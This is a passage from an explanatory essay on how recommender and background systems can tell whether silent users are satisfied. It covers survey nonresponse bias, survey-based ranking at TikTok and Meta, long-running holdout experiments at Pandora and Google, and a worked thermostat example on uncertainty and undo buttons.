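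People who give feedback can be much happier than people who don't. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) examined a year of customer service chats at Samsung. Only 16.2% of chats ended with the customer answering a one-question survey, and 79.7% of those customers rated the chat average or better. The researchers trained a neural network to predict ratings from the text and timing of the chats. For the chats without a rating, it predicted that only 45.5% of customers would have chosen average or better. Combining the two groups gives about 51%, far below the 80% from the survey alone.

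The 45.5% is a prediction, though, from a network trained only on data from people who answered. The network may misclassify customers as annoyed when they write tersely and leave without rating because they are busy.

A more common correction gives extra weight to people who resemble those who seldom reply. Suppose an app invites 1,000 frequent and 1,000 occasional users to give feedback. Of the frequent users, 200 reply and 160 are satisfied. Of the occasional users, 50 reply and 20 are satisfied. Overall, 72% of the replies are positive. If each frequent user who replied counts for five people and each occasional user for twenty, the figure falls to 60%. This is the same inverse-propensity weighting that corrects clicks for exposure, and it has the same weakness, since it can't recover the views of people who never reply. It also doesn't help if satisfied occasional users were more likely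 to reply than dissatisfied ones.

### Surveys inside the ranking

Social networks use survey answers both to check their feeds and to order them. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes TikTok's method. The app sometimes asks people in the feed whether they liked a recent video or whether a video is suitable for the platform. A model learns to predict how each person would answer about each video, including the great majority they were never asked about. These predictions count towards a video's score, alongside predictions of likes, follows and other actions. A second model predicts how likely each person is to submit an answer, and the first model gives more weight to answers from people who rarely do. After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

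Facebook does something similar for its short videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company asks a random share of users one question a day about how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A small model trained on the survey answers, which uses the main ranker's predictions as inputs, raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. In this case, engagement rose too, by 5.2%.

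The wording of a survey question affects what a ranker learns. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large video platform, each answered about 59,000 to 76,000 times. The questions asked whether the video had been worth the person's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. The surveys appeared at random, even after skipped videos, so they reached some people who would otherwise have given no sign of what they thought. Adding answers to the third question raised the accuracy of predicting who would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to the other two made no significant difference.

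The third question is clearly the best for a company that wants people to return. It is less clearly the best for the people themselves, because someone can expect to come back to videos they wish they could give up. If "worth your time" doesn't help predict who returns, one possible explanation is that people return to many things that aren't worth their time.

Frequent surveys also wear people out. The 2025 paper *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* describes surveys as a valuable way to hear from "passive" readers who rarely click, but reports that its team's weekly surveys got very low engagement, despite efforts to keep them short. LinkedIn's *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) calls it crucial to keep the number of surveys each user gets constant as the company adds new ones.

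### Keeping comparison groups for years

A survey of current users misses people who have already left. To include them, a company can randomly assign people to different versions of a service, keep each person on the same version for a long time, and compare how many remain in each group. Some people leave because they move house or lose interest, but these departures should be equally common in every group, so any difference between the groups is due to the version.

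In the largest experiment of this kind, the internet radio service Pandora ran an advertising experiment on almost 35 million listeners for 21 months from June 2014 (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Listeners in nine groups got three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break. A larger control group kept the standard four breaks, with an average of 1.5 advertisements in each. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, so the nine groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour, compared with 3.6 in the control group. Pandora phased in the changes over six weeks in case a sudden increase was jarring.

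By the final month, the group with the most advertisements listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more. Each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. These differences took 12 to 15 months to level off. An experiment lasting a month or two could have underestimated the final effect by a factor of three.

About 40% of the lost listening came from people who didn't use Pandora at all in the last month. Another 42% came from people who listened on fewer days, and only 18% came from people who listened for less time on the days they used it. A survey of current listeners would have missed the first group. More advertisements also led more listeners to buy the ad-free version at $4.99 a month, which is a clearer objection than listening less.

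Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate these effects without the experiment, by comparing listeners who happened to hear more or fewer advertisements. Several standard methods gave misleading answers, and some indicated that more advertisements led to fewer subscriptions, the opposite of the experimental result.

A later Pandora experiment, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, covered more than seven million users over 18 months and confirmed that people adjust slowly, and at different speeds for different actions. Once again, the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, but the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. A company that ended its test when subscriptions settled would stop too soon to measure the full effect on listening.

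### Separating today's setting from its history

Google's work on advertising blindness, the tendency of people to stop clicking on search advertisements, addressed a further problem. If one group of users has seen more advertisements than another for three months, a plain comparison of their click rates mixes what people have learned with the effect of the different advertisements they see today.

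Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two solutions. One is to show both groups identical pages at the end of the experiment, so that any remaining difference must come from the past three months. The other gives results during the experiment. Each day, Google picks a fresh group of users who have otherwise seen the ordinary pages, and shows them the version with more advertisements for that day only. Both groups are then looking at the same version, so if the fresh group clicks on 10 in every 100 advertisements and the long-term group on 9 (invented figures), the long-term group has become less willing to click.

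*Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper that the article summarises, reports that people became more or less willing to click depending on how relevant earlier advertisements had been and how good the pages behind them were. As a result, Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years. But each comparison took about three months, so even Google had very few data points for predicting the effect of the next change.

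The same design would work for a thermostat. Each evening, a company could set a new group of homes to 66°F for one night and compare how often the occupants overrode the setting with how often people did in homes kept at 66°F all winter. If people in the long-term homes overrode it less, they had either grown used to the temperature or given up on the thermostat. A survey, or a check on whether they had started using electric heaters, could help show which.

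Long comparisons keep some people for months or years on a version that the company suspects is worse. They also need large groups. Only about 4% of devices left Xcel's thermostat programme each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%, a utility would need roughly 6,700 devices in each group and would have to wait a year.

Silence doesn't always hide discontent. Facebook keeps a holdout group, which Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* as users who see none of the changes the company is testing. Collis and colleagues used this group for a nine-year study of ads. Pavlus reports in *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* that people seem not to mind the ads, or else the good and bad effects are too small to notice. The Pandora result may have been different because music listeners can't scroll past an ad as Facebook users can.

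### Announcing the change and offering an undo

A company can also make silence a stronger sign of approval by announcing each change and offering an easy way to reverse it. A thermostat might send a message at 6 p.m. saying that it will lower the bedrooms from 68°F to 66°F at 11 p.m., with a button to keep them at 68°F. If the message also gives a deadline and says that the change will go ahead without a reply, it meets Simmons's conditions for anyone who reads it.

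In the earlier invented thermostat example, 80% of homes were content with a change and the rest seldom noticed it. One silent night raised the probability that a home was content from 80% to 82.5%. If 80% of the discontented homes read the message and 70% of those press the button, a discontented home stays silent only 44% of the time, and one silent night raises the probability to 90%.

The gain lasts only as long as people keep reading. After months of nightly messages, perhaps 20% of discontented homes still open them. One silent night then raises the probability to just 82%, which is no better than sending nothing. The share of all homes that press the button has also dropped, from about 11% to 3%. A company that didn't track how many people opened its messages would probably conclude from this drop that its schedules had improved.

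Google's results suggest how to slow the decline. If people learn to ignore advertisements after seeing poor ones, they may well learn to ignore important notices after getting trivial ones. A thermostat could send one message for a season's adjustments instead of one for each fraction of a degree, and save separate alerts for changes people would feel. The GDPR recital makes a similar compromise when it says electronic requests for consent should not be "unnecessarily disruptive".

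An undo button also has to reverse the effects of a change. A thermostat can go back to 68°F, but the room takes time to warm up, and a lost night's sleep can't be recovered. A feed can restore its old order tomorrow, but a friend's invitation may have expired by then. For changes like these, the system has to notify people beforehand and give them enough time to act.

### What to do before the results arrive

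These tests take time, but a background system has to choose a temperature tonight, so it should preserve the uncertainty in its estimates. If the evidence is consistent with anywhere from 5% to 40% of silent households being dissatisfied, the software should store that range rather than a single figure from the middle. It shouldn't narrow the range just because another month has passed without overrides.

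The ranker that Bakhshi and colleagues describe acts only on confident predictions from its survey model. It moves a video up if the predicted probability that the person would want to come back for more is above 76%, and down if it is below 38%. Otherwise, it leaves the score alone. This avoids relying on the survey model's uncertain predictions, but the unchanged score still comes largely from predicted engagement, such as clicks, so leaving it alone is not neutral.

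When no choice is neutral, a system can at least prefer changes that are easy to reverse. A new thermostat schedule could lapse after a month unless somebody confirms it. If it lapses, the thermostat would return to the last temperature a person chose. Households that like the new schedule but ignore the request to confirm it would lose the savings it brings, so this makes more sense for a three-degree change than for a half-degree one.

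The company can also save its questions for the homes where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose an unwelcome cut in the heating causes discomfort worth $5 a month to a household of healthy adults and $100 a month to one with a newborn. Answering a question is about $1 of trouble for either household, and the answer would let the company correct the mistake. If between 5% and 40% of silent homes are unhappy with the cut, the expected harm from not asking is between $0.25 and $2 for the adults, so asking them may or may not be worthwhile. For the household with the newborn, it is between $5 and $40, so the company should ask them whatever the true share is. It first has to know about the baby, which it could find out by asking when people enrol.
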